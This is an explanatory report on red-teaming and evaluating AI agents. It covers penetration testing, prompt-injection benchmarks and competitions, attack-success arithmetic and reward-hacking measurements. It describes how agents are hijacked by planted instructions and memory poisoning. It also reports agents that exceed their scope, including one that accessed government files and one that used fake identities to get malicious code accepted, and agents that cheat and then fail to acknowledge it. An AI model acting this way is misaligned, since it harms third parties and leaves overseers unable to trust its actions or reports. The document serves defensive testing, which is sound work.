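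Yang and colleagues got less favourable results when they tested coding agents. The automatic checkers in the three products approved between 54% (Claude Code) and 93% (Codex) of the out-of-scope actions. They probably did worse than in Anthropic's tests because Anthropic's planted commands were plainly dangerous, whereas a command to delete a colleague's file looks just like a command to delete one's own. When the researchers stated the limits explicitly, the checkers missed 8–26% of the 132 actions that had depended on unstated rules, down from 67–92%, and also blocked fewer legitimate actions. The researchers took those statements from the benchmark's own answers, so a real user would probably write less complete ones. Automatic review can spare the approver many prompts, but it still depends on the user to state the limits.

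### Exercises and drills

Security teams test people in several established ways. In a tabletop exercise, the staff who would handle an incident talk through a fictional one without touching any systems. In a live drill, the tester sets off a controlled incident and times the response. In simulated phishing, an organisation sends its own staff a deceptive message and records who acts on it and who reports it. Majumdar and colleagues list phishing and tests of detection and response among security red teams' methods, and want AI red teams to examine how users come to rely too much on a system.

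In a tabletop exercise, the kettle company might suppose that its assistant has paid 40 wrong refunds by five o'clock on a Friday, after the supervisor has left. The staff would have to say who may switch it off and whether that would also stop the refunds already in the queue. Goli (2026) argues in *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer* that a kill switch isn't enough without a tested procedure for halting the agent, revoking its credentials and cancelling queued actions. A live drill on the copy of the refund service could then measure how many refunds go out before someone stops them.

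Response times in real incidents have varied widely. Goli describes an evaluation at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, in which monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system and the team contained the incident within an hour. An OpenAI agent gained access to non-public files on an Australian government portal on June 18, 2026, but Services Australia, the agency responsible, was not notified until September 10. A responder may also know about a problem and decide not to act, as OpenAI's on-call staff did with a run in June 2026. A drill should therefore include a case in which the company has something to lose by stopping the agent.

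Deceptive messages can also come from agents. In the UK evaluation, the agent created fake identities to persuade the human maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. The experiment by Li and colleagues resembles simulated phishing through an agent, and they propose using their platform for training. In the groups with stronger warnings, over 90% of the people who noticed an attack said they would be more cautious in future, but the study didn't follow up on whether they were.

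Anthropic tested individuals recruited for research, as did Li and colleagues. Neither put a company's own approver, operator and responder through the same incident, so their results can't show whether a warning would reach someone with the authority to stop the agent. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that automation leaves people least prepared for the rare events in which their oversight matters most, which is a reason to practise regularly. One drill may not have a lasting effect. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects right after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when one defect-free task came in between.

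## Penetration testing of agent products

In a drill, people rehearse a failure that somebody has already imagined, but penetration testers have to find the failure themselves. Suppose the kettle company hires two outside testers for three weeks and asks them to get a refund they aren't owed. The procedure they follow is much older than AI agents, but most of it still applies.

### Permission and scope

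Breaking into a computer system without permission is a crime in most countries, so a penetration test starts with a written plan. Scarfone and colleagues say the plan should cover what may be tested, who may test it, the logistics, how to handle sensitive data, and what happens if something goes wrong. For intrusive tests, many organisations also write rules of engagement, which authorise the testers to do things that company policy normally forbids, such as attacking a server.

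The plan names the systems the testers may and may not attack. The kettle company might exclude its payroll database, for example. If another organisation runs part of the network, it usually has to consent in writing too. For the assistant, these organisations could include the firm that hosts the mailbox, the developer that serves the model and the delivery firm that runs the parcel-tracking server. The kettle company can't authorise an attack on the delivery firm's computers, even though its assistant uses them.

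The company also has to choose between testing the live system and testing a copy. A live test could pay out real money or expose customers' details. A copy avoids this, but Scarfone and colleagues warn that copies usually differ from the live system in some way, and that testers can miss weaknesses as a result. A copy of the assistant with an empty memory and a tidy mailbox would have this problem. Administrators also sometimes make a test less realistic by tightening their settings beforehand and loosening them afterwards, so some organisations also run unannounced tests.

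### From reconnaissance to retest

Testers can play outsiders, who begin with little more than public information, or insiders, who have an ordinary employee's access. A company that wants both tests usually runs the outside one first. At the kettle company, an outsider could write in as a customer and work out from the replies what the assistant can look up and change, while an insider would have a clerk's login.

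The testers then try to exploit what they have found. The first success often gives them only a little access or information. For example, they may learn that the refund service accepts old approval numbers, which is useful only if they can also send requests from the assistant's account, so they go back to reconnaissance to look for a way to do that. Under the plan, they may have to stop before any step that would cause damage. If they find signs of a real intruder, they should report them immediately and leave the affected systems alone while the company responds.

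Throughout the test, the testers log the time, the tester, the source, the target, the tool and the command. The log helps the company tell the testers from a real attacker, and it protects the testers if something unrelated breaks. They report critical weaknesses as soon as they find them. The final report should cover the weaknesses, their fixes, the level of risk and the root causes. For example, one outdated program may mean that nobody at the company is responsible for updates. The report needs protection because it would show an attacker the company's weaknesses.

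The company first tries each fix on a test system, then gets approval for the change, installs it and checks that it worked. Scarfone and colleagues note that a retest can verify a fix only if it repeats the original test exactly. Having staff sign a statement that they made the changes is cheaper, but then nobody has checked the result.

### What changes when the target is an agent

One demonstration is usually enough to prove a conventional flaw, such as a refund service that accepts old approval numbers, but a planted instruction might work on the assistant in only one run out of five. The testers therefore have to report how many times they tried the attack, along with the model version, the harness settings and the contents of the memory. The retest also needs enough runs, because an attack that works one time in five would fail five times in a row about a third of the time even if nobody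 had fixed anything.

The scope document also needs new entries. Scarfone and colleagues (2008) define scope mainly by systems and their network addresses. Someone attacking the assistant may need only an email account, so the testers need permission to plant content in mailboxes, shared documents, web pages and tool descriptions. They also need a plan for removing it, because a test message that the assistant saves as a note could affect a real customer weeks after the testers have left.

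A test is also harder to tell from a real attack when it reaches the agent through content the agent reads. The 2008 guide suggests recording testers' computer addresses so that administrators can recognise their activity, but an agent makes the harmful request from its own account. Testers could instead use marked customer accounts and order numbers, and keep the full text the model received before each action.

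The biggest difference is in how the flaws are fixed. The company can change the refund service so that it never accepts an old approval number. If it changes the model's instructions instead, planted text might succeed in 2% of runs rather than 20%, and an attacker who sends 100 emails could still expect about two to work. Drawing on their work at Microsoft, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* that measures such as cleaning up inputs and training models to rank instructions can reduce this risk but not eliminate it. They advise assuming that a model given untrusted text may output anything, including any private information in its input. A report on an agent should therefore state whether each fix blocks an attack or only makes it less likely to succeed. In the second case, someone at the company has to decide whether to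 accept the remaining risk.

Test results also go out of date faster. Because penetration tests are expensive and risky, Scarfone and colleagues suggest that one a year may be enough. But the kettle company might change its assistant's model, tools or instructions several times a year.

### Microsoft's 100 products

Microsoft's AI red team had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products by October 2024. Microsoft set up the team in 2018 to look for conventional security flaws and ways to fool older machine-learning models. Bullwinkel and colleagues divide the products into models, which customers typically reach through a cloud service, and systems, which build a model into an assistant, plugin or other application. In 2021, the team worked mainly on application security. After ChatGPT appeared in 2022 and Microsoft released Bing Chat in February 2023, more of the products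 connected a model to tools, databases and outside sources, and the team did more testing for harmful content.

The team describes each finding with a five-part scheme. The table applies it to one of the published cases.

| Part | Meaning | In the published case |
|---|---|---|
| System | The model or application under test | An application that processed video with generative AI |
| Actor | The person the testers imitate | A hostile user |
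| Techniques | The stages and methods of the attack | Scanning the service, then uploading a specially made video file |
| Weakness | The flaw that makes the attack possible | An outdated version of FFmpeg, a widely used video component |
| Impact | The harm that could follow | Access to internal resources and greater privileges |

This flaw was in the old component, not the model. It allowed server-side request forgery, in which an outsider gets a server to send requests to places the outsider can't reach. The service's owners updated the component and moved it to an isolated environment without access to network resources.

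The actor in the scheme doesn't have to be hostile, because ordinary people can also trigger harmful behaviour. In another case, the testers played distressed users talking to a chatbot. The team recommends starting with the impact and working backwards to the ways somebody could cause it. At the kettle company, testers would start with money going to the wrong person and then ask who could make that happen, by accident or on purpose.

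Bullwinkel and colleagues found that simple, handwritten attacks often worked at least as well as mathematically optimised ones. The optimised attacks usually need full access to the model, which most commercial products don't give. The most effective attacks often combined several weaknesses. In one operation, the testers used prompts to learn about a product's internal functions, then used an indirect prompt injection to make it run code that extracted private user data.

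The account has some gaps as evidence about agents. Four of its five case studies concern harmful or biased output from a model, and none follows an agent through a task with real permissions. The paper also doesn't give the number of flaws the team found or the share that Microsoft fixed. Microsoft's red team only identifies risks, and the product teams develop the fixes. This separation avoids a conflict of interest that Scarfone and colleagues warn about, but a product team with other priorities can leave a good finding unaddressed. Microsoft used repeated rounds of attack and repair for its Phi-3 models, and the paper suggests that having attackers and defenders work together continuously may be better than a single round.

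In April 2025, Microsoft's red team published *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper that separates security failures from safety failures, and failures that are new with agents from those already known in other AI systems. In its case study, the team used an email to plant a false instruction in an email assistant's memory. The attack succeeded 40% of the time at first, and more than 80% of the time after the team told the assistant to check its memory before replying, a change that a customer might make to improve the assistant.

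### What PyRIT and garak automate

Microsoft's team had too many products to test by hand, so it built the open-source Python Risk Identification Toolkit (PyRIT). A tester chooses a target and a goal. PyRIT takes prompts from a dataset, can reword or translate them, sends them to the target and scores the replies, often with another model. It can also run conversations in which an attacking model adapts each message to the last reply. Because PyRIT can repeat an attack many times and logs every exchange, it helps testers estimate how often a failure occurs. Bullwinkel and colleagues still rely on human experts to judge answers in fields such as medicine and cybersecurity, where automated scoring is less reliable.

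NVIDIA, the chip company, makes another open-source tool, garak, which works more like a scanner that checks a network for known flaws. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes garak as having dozens of categories of probe, including prompt injection, bias and false statements, and using detectors to analyse the answers. Promptfoo, a similar tool, reads its test cases from a configuration file. The kettle company could keep such a file and run the same tests whenever it changes the model.

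The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) compares PyRIT with the requirements of an agent-testing guide that the alliance helped write. The table summarises its findings.

| What the tester needs | What PyRIT provides |
|---|---|
| Large numbers of prompts and long hostile conversations | Full support |
| Scores and a record of every exchange | Full support, but the tester has to produce the report |
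| Evidence that an agent misused a tool | Only what the model writes about using the tool |
| Signs that behaviour changes over a long task | Long conversations, but no built-in way to detect the change |
| The agent's internal state | No support |
| Tests of several agents working together | No support |

A tester can use PyRIT to tell the kettle company's model that it is now an administrator and record whether the model accepts the role. The permissions of the assistant's account stay the same, because roles and permissions in a PyRIT test exist only in the text. Even if the model accepts the role, the database may still reject its requests, and a refusal by the model doesn't show what the database would allow. PyRIT doesn't cover network intrusion or ways around a login either, so it would have been little help with Microsoft's outdated video component.

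A tester can connect PyRIT to a simulated environment or to the harness's own records, but has to build the connection. The Cloud Security Alliance also found PyRIT hard for beginners to use. Testers repeatedly have to find a model that will write the attacks, since many refuse. The alliance's test set-up used GPT-4, which was old by June 2026, but the gaps in the table come from PyRIT's design and would remain with a newer model.

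Some vendors are now automating the set-up too. Dheekonda, who worked on Microsoft's study of 100 products, is now at Dreadnode, a security company. With Pearce and Landers, he built an agent that takes a goal in ordinary language, chooses from more than 45 types of attack, runs them and sorts the findings by severity. Its attacks on Meta's Llama Scout succeeded about 85% of the time without any human-written code. Dheekonda and colleagues say the agent reduces weeks of work to hours. However, the target was a model on its own, so the demonstration doesn't show that the agent can find a flaw in a refund service or an approval screen.

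### AI agents as testers

AI agents have become much better at attacking ordinary networks, which is a large part of a penetration tester's job. The UK AI Security Institute measures this skill on cyber ranges, which are imitation networks for practising attacks. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps per attempt.

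By December, two OpenAI models had solved a much harder range called Zero Energy. According to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both succeeded in every completed run without human help, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a company network whose design had been through a security review and had no planted way in. This makes the range a better model of a penetration test than a puzzle with a known solution, because real testers don't know whether they will find a way in.

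Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing. The conditions were favourable, since no security team was watching and a setup error gave the model a head start. The institute had also switched off the safeguards that limit the model's use for hacking, so a penetration tester with the public version might get less help.

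Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found a similar improvement on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of easy challenges, 30% of medium ones and 39% of hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any "Elite" challenges, the top category. The difficulty labels are evidently rough, because both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones.

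Besides breaking in, a penetration tester has to stay within scope, judge how serious a flaw is and explain it to the owner. Scope is a particular concern because Claude models in Anthropic's hacking tests gained access to strangers' systems through a misconfigured connection. A company that uses an agent as a tester should therefore block the agent's access to everything outside the agreed scope and not rely on instructions alone.

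The low cost could let companies test more often. At $50 a run, the kettle company could afford a test after every major change instead of once a year, although a person would still have to check the findings. Attackers can benefit from the same prices. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the result by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now.

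### Weaknesses in the testing agents

A testing agent is itself an agent stack. It usually has broad permissions and reads text that its target controls. In *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team*, Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues (2026) examined 12 popular open-source testing agents, using seven models. They assumed that the attacker controlled the system under test and knew nothing about the agent or its operator, and they switched on the strongest protections each agent offered.

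In 10 of the 12 agents, the attacker could take over the operator's own computer. Three of those 10 had no sandbox, so an attacker who controlled the agent also controlled the computer. In most of the others, the sandbox had more permissions than it needed or too little separation from the rest of the system. The attack worked almost every time, even with leading models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. It didn't use explicit hidden instructions, so a filter that looks for them might not have helped.

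The attacker could also turn all 12 agents against targets outside the agreed scope. Where the agents had scope checks, these mostly inspected the model's requests before execution, and an attacker who controlled the environment where the commands ran could bypass that inspection. Either failure would be serious for the kettle company's testers, because the operator's computer may hold the company's credentials and a draft list of its weaknesses, and an agent that leaves its scope could attack organisations that never gave permission.

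Pasquini and colleagues recommend designing the system as if an attacker already controlled the part that runs commands. That part should hold no credentials and have as few permissions as possible. All its traffic should pass through a separate gateway that blocks addresses outside the scope, and neither the model nor the command environment should be able to change that scope. They have no reliable solution for memory poisoning, so they advise sharing as little memory as possible between engagements.

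Commercial testing services may be better protected than these open-source agents. A company that tests its own products is also unlikely to face a target that an attacker fully controls. But Pasquini and colleagues point out that a model's mistake could cause the same damage without an attacker, and the same limits would contain it.

### Bug bounties and flaw disclosure

People the company never hired find many flaws. In software security, the finder usually reports the flaw privately and gives the company time to fix it before publishing the details, as happened with EchoLeak. Some companies also run bug bounties, which pay for valid reports under published rules.

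Many AI flaws are harder to report this way. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that people can usually reproduce a conventional vulnerability, explain it and agree on how serious it is. When a prompt produces harmful text, the person who reports it may not know how often it works or why, and people may disagree about whether the text is harmful. A company employee could try the reported prompt once, get a harmless answer and close the case.

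Shayne Longpre and colleagues argued in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) that systems for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI were far behind those in software security. They proposed a standard report form and rules of engagement for researchers. They also wanted developers to accept reports about a wide range of flaws and give researchers legal protection. Finally, they proposed a shared system for sending reports to every organisation affected, because an attack on one developer's model often works on another's. A flaw in a single agent stack can also affect several organisations. If a customer finds a way to make the kettle company's assistant leak data, the company, the maker of the harness and the developer of the model may each need to know.

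Some developers have since made reporting easier. In October 2025, Google launched a bounty programme for its AI products that pays up to $30,000, with the highest rewards for attacks that make a product take harmful actions in somebody's account. Google excludes jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, and asks people to report harmful content through the product's feedback button. Neither the bounty programme nor the feedback button covers the kettle company's assistant, so somebody who finds a flaw there depends on the company to publish a contact address and promise not to take legal action.

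## Simulated deployments and how results are measured

A simulated deployment is a mock workplace with imitation accounts, data and tools. Testers use it to find out how often the kettle company's assistant would pay a wrong refund, and whether a new model would do better. To do this, they have to run the assistant hundreds of times from the same starting point, without paying out real money or writing to real customers. Bug reports and penetration tests can't provide these measurements, because a bug report describes one failure and a penetration test describes what one team managed in a few weeks.

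### Building a mock workplace

Many simulated deployment tests follow AgentDojo, which researchers at ETH Zurich released in 2024. It imitates an office with email, a calendar and cloud storage, along with a bank, a travel-booking service and a Slack workspace. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts more than 900 pairings of a legitimate task with an attacker's task in these settings.

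| Part | What the tester prepares | At the kettle company |
|---|---|---|
| Starting data | Imitation records, identical at the start of every run | A mailbox of invented messages, an order database and an empty payment ledger |
| Tools | Functions that read and change those records | Mail, order lookup and refunds |
| Legitimate task | A request that an honest user would make | Deal with the message about the broken kettle |
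| Entry point | A place where an outsider could write | The body of the customer's message |
| Check on the final state | A program that inspects the records after the run | A comparison of the ledger with the refund that was due |

The tester puts the attacker's text into the entry point, among the content normally found there, and gives the agent the user's task. The agent then works on the task with its tools until it stops. Afterwards, a short program checks whether the agent did what the user asked and whether it did what the attacker wanted. In a simulated bank, for example, the program can look for a transfer to the attacker's account.

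The program always gives the same verdict on the same records, while a model acting as judge may not. But the program detects only the changes that the tester thought to check for. If the kettle company's check covers only the payment ledger, the assistant could pay the right refund, email the customer list to a stranger and still pass.

AgentDojo also gives the agent each attacker's task openly, as if the user had asked for it. This shows whether the agent can do the task at all. Zhu and Yang warned that a low attack success rate can hide an agent's inability to do so.

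### A tougher test from 2026

AgentDojo covers only agents that call tools. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader set of 41 scenarios called the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. Gray Swan, an AI security company, designed it with the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. In 18 scenarios, the agent uses tools for work such as shopping, healthcare and finance. In 15 it edits software, and in the other 8 it uses a computer's screen, mouse and keyboard.

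The software scenarios use copies of real open-source projects, and the entry points are places an outsider could plausibly control, such as a comment or a configuration file. The harmful action resembles the agent's ordinary work. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent email, and the attacker tries to get the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read. A filter that looks for actions unrelated to the task would have trouble catching this.

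Users mostly see an agent's final reply, so Dziemian and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the agent takes the harmful action and its reply gives no sign of it. Requiring concealment makes the test stricter for the attacker than AgentDojo's. If an agent deletes a customer's order and then mentions it, the attack counts as a failure even though the order is gone. In 32 of the scenarios, a program checks the action and a model grades the reply. Seven use only a program and two use only a model.

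In other ways, the test favours the attacker, who can read the conversation so far and knows exactly which action to aim for. A real attacker would usually have to find these things out first. But the simulated attacker can't adapt within a conversation, because the agent takes only one turn after reading the planted text. Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are in a single turn, not an estimate of how often attacks happen in practice.

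### Attack success and task success

The simplest way to prevent every attack is to build an agent that does nothing. Testers therefore measure useful work alongside security. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, define three rates:

- **Attack success rate** is the share of attacked runs in which the agent completes the attacker's task.
- **Task success** is the share of runs without an attack in which the agent completes the user's task. He and colleagues call this benign utility.
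- **Task success under attack** is the share of attacked runs in which the agent completes the user's task.

Suppose a tester plants an instruction in the customer's message and runs the kettle company's assistant 100 times.

| What the assistant does | Runs |
|---|---|
| Pays the right refund and ignores the planted instruction | 60 |
| Stops work without paying anyone | 25 |
| Pays the right refund and the attacker as well | 10 |
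| Pays only the attacker | 5 |

The attack success rate is 15%, from the last two rows. Task success under attack is 70%, from the first and third rows, and it includes ten runs in which the company lost money. A buyer who saw only these two percentages couldn't tell that the assistant behaved correctly in just 60 runs. To count those runs directly, a tester can score each one as

r = u × (1 − a)

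where u is 1 if the agent completed the user's task and 0 otherwise, and a is 1 if it completed the attacker's task and 0 otherwise. The score is 1 only when the agent did its job and the attack failed. He and colleagues use this score as a reward when they train agents to resist attacks.

Their experiments show why all three rates matter. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, in four ways to resist planted instructions. The strongest attack hijacked the version with the lowest attack success rate in 15% of cases. But that version completed only 15% of ordinary tasks with no attacker present, the fewest of the four and down from 40% before the training. It may have learned to abandon a task whenever it read anything that looked like an instruction.

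### The 2025 Gray Swan competition

Gray Swan opened its mock workplaces to the public to collect more attacks than a research team could invent. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, published in July 2025 by Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, reports on the contest, which ran from March 8 to April 6 that year. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking agents running on 22 models in 44 scenarios. They made about 1.8 million attempts, and over 62,000 of these got an agent to break its own policy.

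Each scenario gave the agent a job, a set of simulated tools and some rules. In one, a medical clerk agent could look up 100 patients but was allowed to discuss only the current user's records, and participants tried to get someone else's. In another, the law capped the price of insulin at $35 a vial, and participants had to make a sales agent charge at least $350. Automated judges scored the attempts, and government experts were available for appeals. The sponsors included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose models were under attack, but participants didn't know which model they were facing.

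On average, indirect attacks succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks. For actions that the agent's rules prohibited, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. The scenarios for the two kinds of attack weren't matched, so the gap may partly reflect easier scenarios for indirect attacks. It still suggests that the kettle company should worry more about attacks hidden in customers' messages than about attacks typed by its clerks.

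The contest's success rate also depends heavily on what the tester divides by. Dividing 62,000 successes by 1.8 million attempts gives 3.4%. The paper's overall average is 12.7%, probably because it counts successes per user session, and a session can include several attempts. Since participants broke every model in every scenario at least once, the success rate per scenario is 100%. All three figures are correct, but the highest matters most to a company whose attackers can keep trying, even though a vendor would prefer the lowest.

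Many attacks carried over from one model to another. Attacks that worked on the most resistant models tended to work on weaker ones too, and models from the same developer often shared weaknesses. With only minor changes, one attack succeeded in 58% of the scenarios on one Google model, 50% on another and 45% on a third. So if the kettle company keeps a second model in reserve, an attack that works on the main model may well work on the reserve too.

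Gray Swan then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran them against 19 models, including some that hadn't been in the contest. A single attempt made the model break the rules in 20% to 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model, and ten attempts did so in nearly all scenarios for most models. These figures are much higher than the contest's because this test used only attacks that had already succeeded.

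### US government tests with new attacks

*AgentDojo* (2024) describes its own attacks as relatively simple and suggests adding more sophisticated ones. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body within NIST, added such attacks with help from the UK AI Security Institute. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, describes tests of an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then among the models most resistant to AgentDojo's attacks.

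The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. The team then wrote new attacks for this model, using some of the tasks in the mock office and reserving the others for the final test. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time on those reserved tasks. The new attacks also worked in the bank, the travel service and the Slack workspace, although the team had developed them only in the office. The model hadn't changed, so the 11% had mostly measured its resistance to old attacks.

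CAISI also added more damaging goals, such as running a program from an unknown website and sending all of a user's cloud files to a stranger. Across five goals of varying severity, attacks succeeded in an average of 57% of single attempts, but the rate differed widely between goals. The agent often ran the malicious program, which could let an attacker take over the user's computer. It less often completed a long sequence of stealing files, deleting them and demanding a ransom. The average gives sending an innocuous email to a stranger the same weight as either of these.

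When CAISI tried each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attack had a 57% chance on every try, 25 tries would have been almost certain to succeed. The average reached only 80% because some goals were easy to achieve while others remained difficult however often the team tried. A tester should therefore repeat each attack and report each goal separately. *AutoPI* (2026) accounts for repetition with "ASR@k", the share of scenarios in which at least one of the first k attempts succeeds.

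### Results from the newer scenarios

The competition that NIST described as having over 250,000 attempts was built on the 41 newer scenarios. After removing exact duplicates, Dziemian and colleagues counted 271,588 attempts by 464 people against 13 models, and 8,648 successes. The attack success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The success rate here also depends on the denominator. Participants could try an attack several times and submit only the attempts that looked promising. Successes made up 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions. Participants also chose which models and scenarios to attack, and a small number of skilled people found a large share of the successes. However, most models faced between 130 and 160 people, and the rates didn't clearly depend on how many people had attacked a model. The organisers also switched off extended reasoning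 for most models to make the comparison fairer, so a customer who leaves it on may see different results.

Some types of attack worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on models from several developers. According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, attacks that beat more resistant models were especially likely to work on less resistant ones, but attacks rarely transferred the other way. This matches the 2025 result. A tester with limited time should start with attacks that have already worked on a more resistant model, because little can be learned when an attack taken from a less resistant model fails.

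### The arithmetic of small rates

A rate of 0.5% or 2% sounds low, but an attacker can usually try more than once. Suppose a planted instruction has a 2% chance of working on the kettle company's assistant. Each email then has a 98% chance of failing. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 emails works is

1 − (1 − 0.02)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64

or about 64%. The table applies the same formula to the lowest and highest rates from the newer competition.

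| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in 10 attempts | In 50 attempts | In 300 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 22% | 78% |
| 2% | 18% | 64% | 99.8% |
| 8.5% | 59% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

Real attempts are rarely independent. If one email fails because the refund tool can't do what the attacker wants, the next 49 will fail for the same reason, and the formula overstates the risk. An attacker who learns from each failure may do better than the formula predicts. The formula also assumes that nobody notices 50 strange emails, and a company can reduce the risk by blocking a sender after the first few.

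A test with no failures at all also leaves some doubt. Suppose the assistant resists an attack in 300 independent runs. If the attack's true success rate were p, the chance of seeing no successes would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The largest p that is still compatible with the result, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.01

The true attack success rate could therefore still be about 1%. The rule of three puts the upper limit at roughly 3/n after n clean runs, so a company that wants to show a rate below 0.1% needs about 3,000 clean runs. If the rate were 1%, an attacker with 100 independent tries would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

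The rule covers only the attacks the tester ran. CAISI could have run the old AgentDojo attacks thousands of times and measured their 11% success rate very precisely without learning anything about the attack that worked 81% of the time.

Independence matters again when a company relies on two safeguards. Suppose a filter misses 10% of attacks and a human supervisor also misses 10%. If their failures are independent, only 1% of attacks get past both, because 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01. In general, the second number must be the supervisor's miss rate on attacks that got past the filter. That rate may well be higher than 10%, because a message that looks ordinary enough to get past the filter may also look ordinary to a person. If the supervisor misses half of those messages, 5% of attacks get through, and if the supervisor misses all of them, 10% do.

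In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, 10.4% of the dangerous commands passed both the automatic check and the human testers. If the two had failed independently, about 9.5% would have, so their failures overlapped slightly more than chance would predict. To measure two safeguards together, a tester has to run the same attacks through the two and count how many get past both.

### Comparing how often agents cheat

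Researchers can also use a mock workplace to test agents when nobody is attacking them. On December 1, 2026, Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, which the company calls reward hacking. It covers 20 models in the same 25 scenarios, and a model's score is the average share of runs in which it cheated.

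*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes scenarios set in 11 environments, with Gray Swan running each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using and didn't file a report. The agent would have received full marks on a final-state check that measured only free space.

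The table gives the scores of eight models, four of them as reported in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
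| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Every model was tested on the same scenarios, so differences in the scenarios can't explain these gaps. The developer's name is a poor guide to a model's rate, since Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%. The difference between 0.8% and 1.1% is too small to matter to a buyer. An average over 25 scenarios can also hide a problem concentrated in one of them. A model that cheated in one run out of five in a single scenario, and never in the others, would score 0.8%. If that scenario resembled the kettle company's refund queue, the company would face a rate of 20%.

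Cheating is harder to score than a payment to the wrong account, because somebody has to decide what the task allowed. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) points out that human inspectors and model judges can both be unreliable, and deliberately builds shortcuts into the tasks so that a program can detect when an agent takes one. This method is reliable for the planted shortcuts, but an agent may find others.

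Asking the agent afterwards doesn't work well either. The UK's AI Security Institute found that models often failed to acknowledge attempted cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules. The institute's tests measure hacking skill, and a model cheats if it uses a banned shortcut to reach a hidden target. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives cheating rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6-Sol. Each rate comes from 475 runs and has a margin of error of about three percentage points either way, so the order of the three models could be due to chance. The rates also can't be compared with Gray Swan's, because the tasks and the definitions of cheating differ.

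### Duplicate findings

Developers often run an automated attacker against an agent, keep every attack that works and retrain the agent to resist them. The *PIPETTE* study by He and colleagues tested whether a more successful attacker leads to a better defence. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that a collection of 7,000 successful attacks was less useful than one of 4,000, although the larger collection seems more thorough.

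The researchers used two attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on 560 practice tasks. Against Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, PISmith succeeded on 69% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and produced 4,282. The researchers then retrained two models on each set of attacks, either by reinforcement learning or by having them imitate correct behaviour. They tested every retrained model against three new kinds of attack on 40 AgentDojo cases. The table shows how many cases the most successful of the three attacks worked on.

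| Model and training method | Retrained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Retrained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 |

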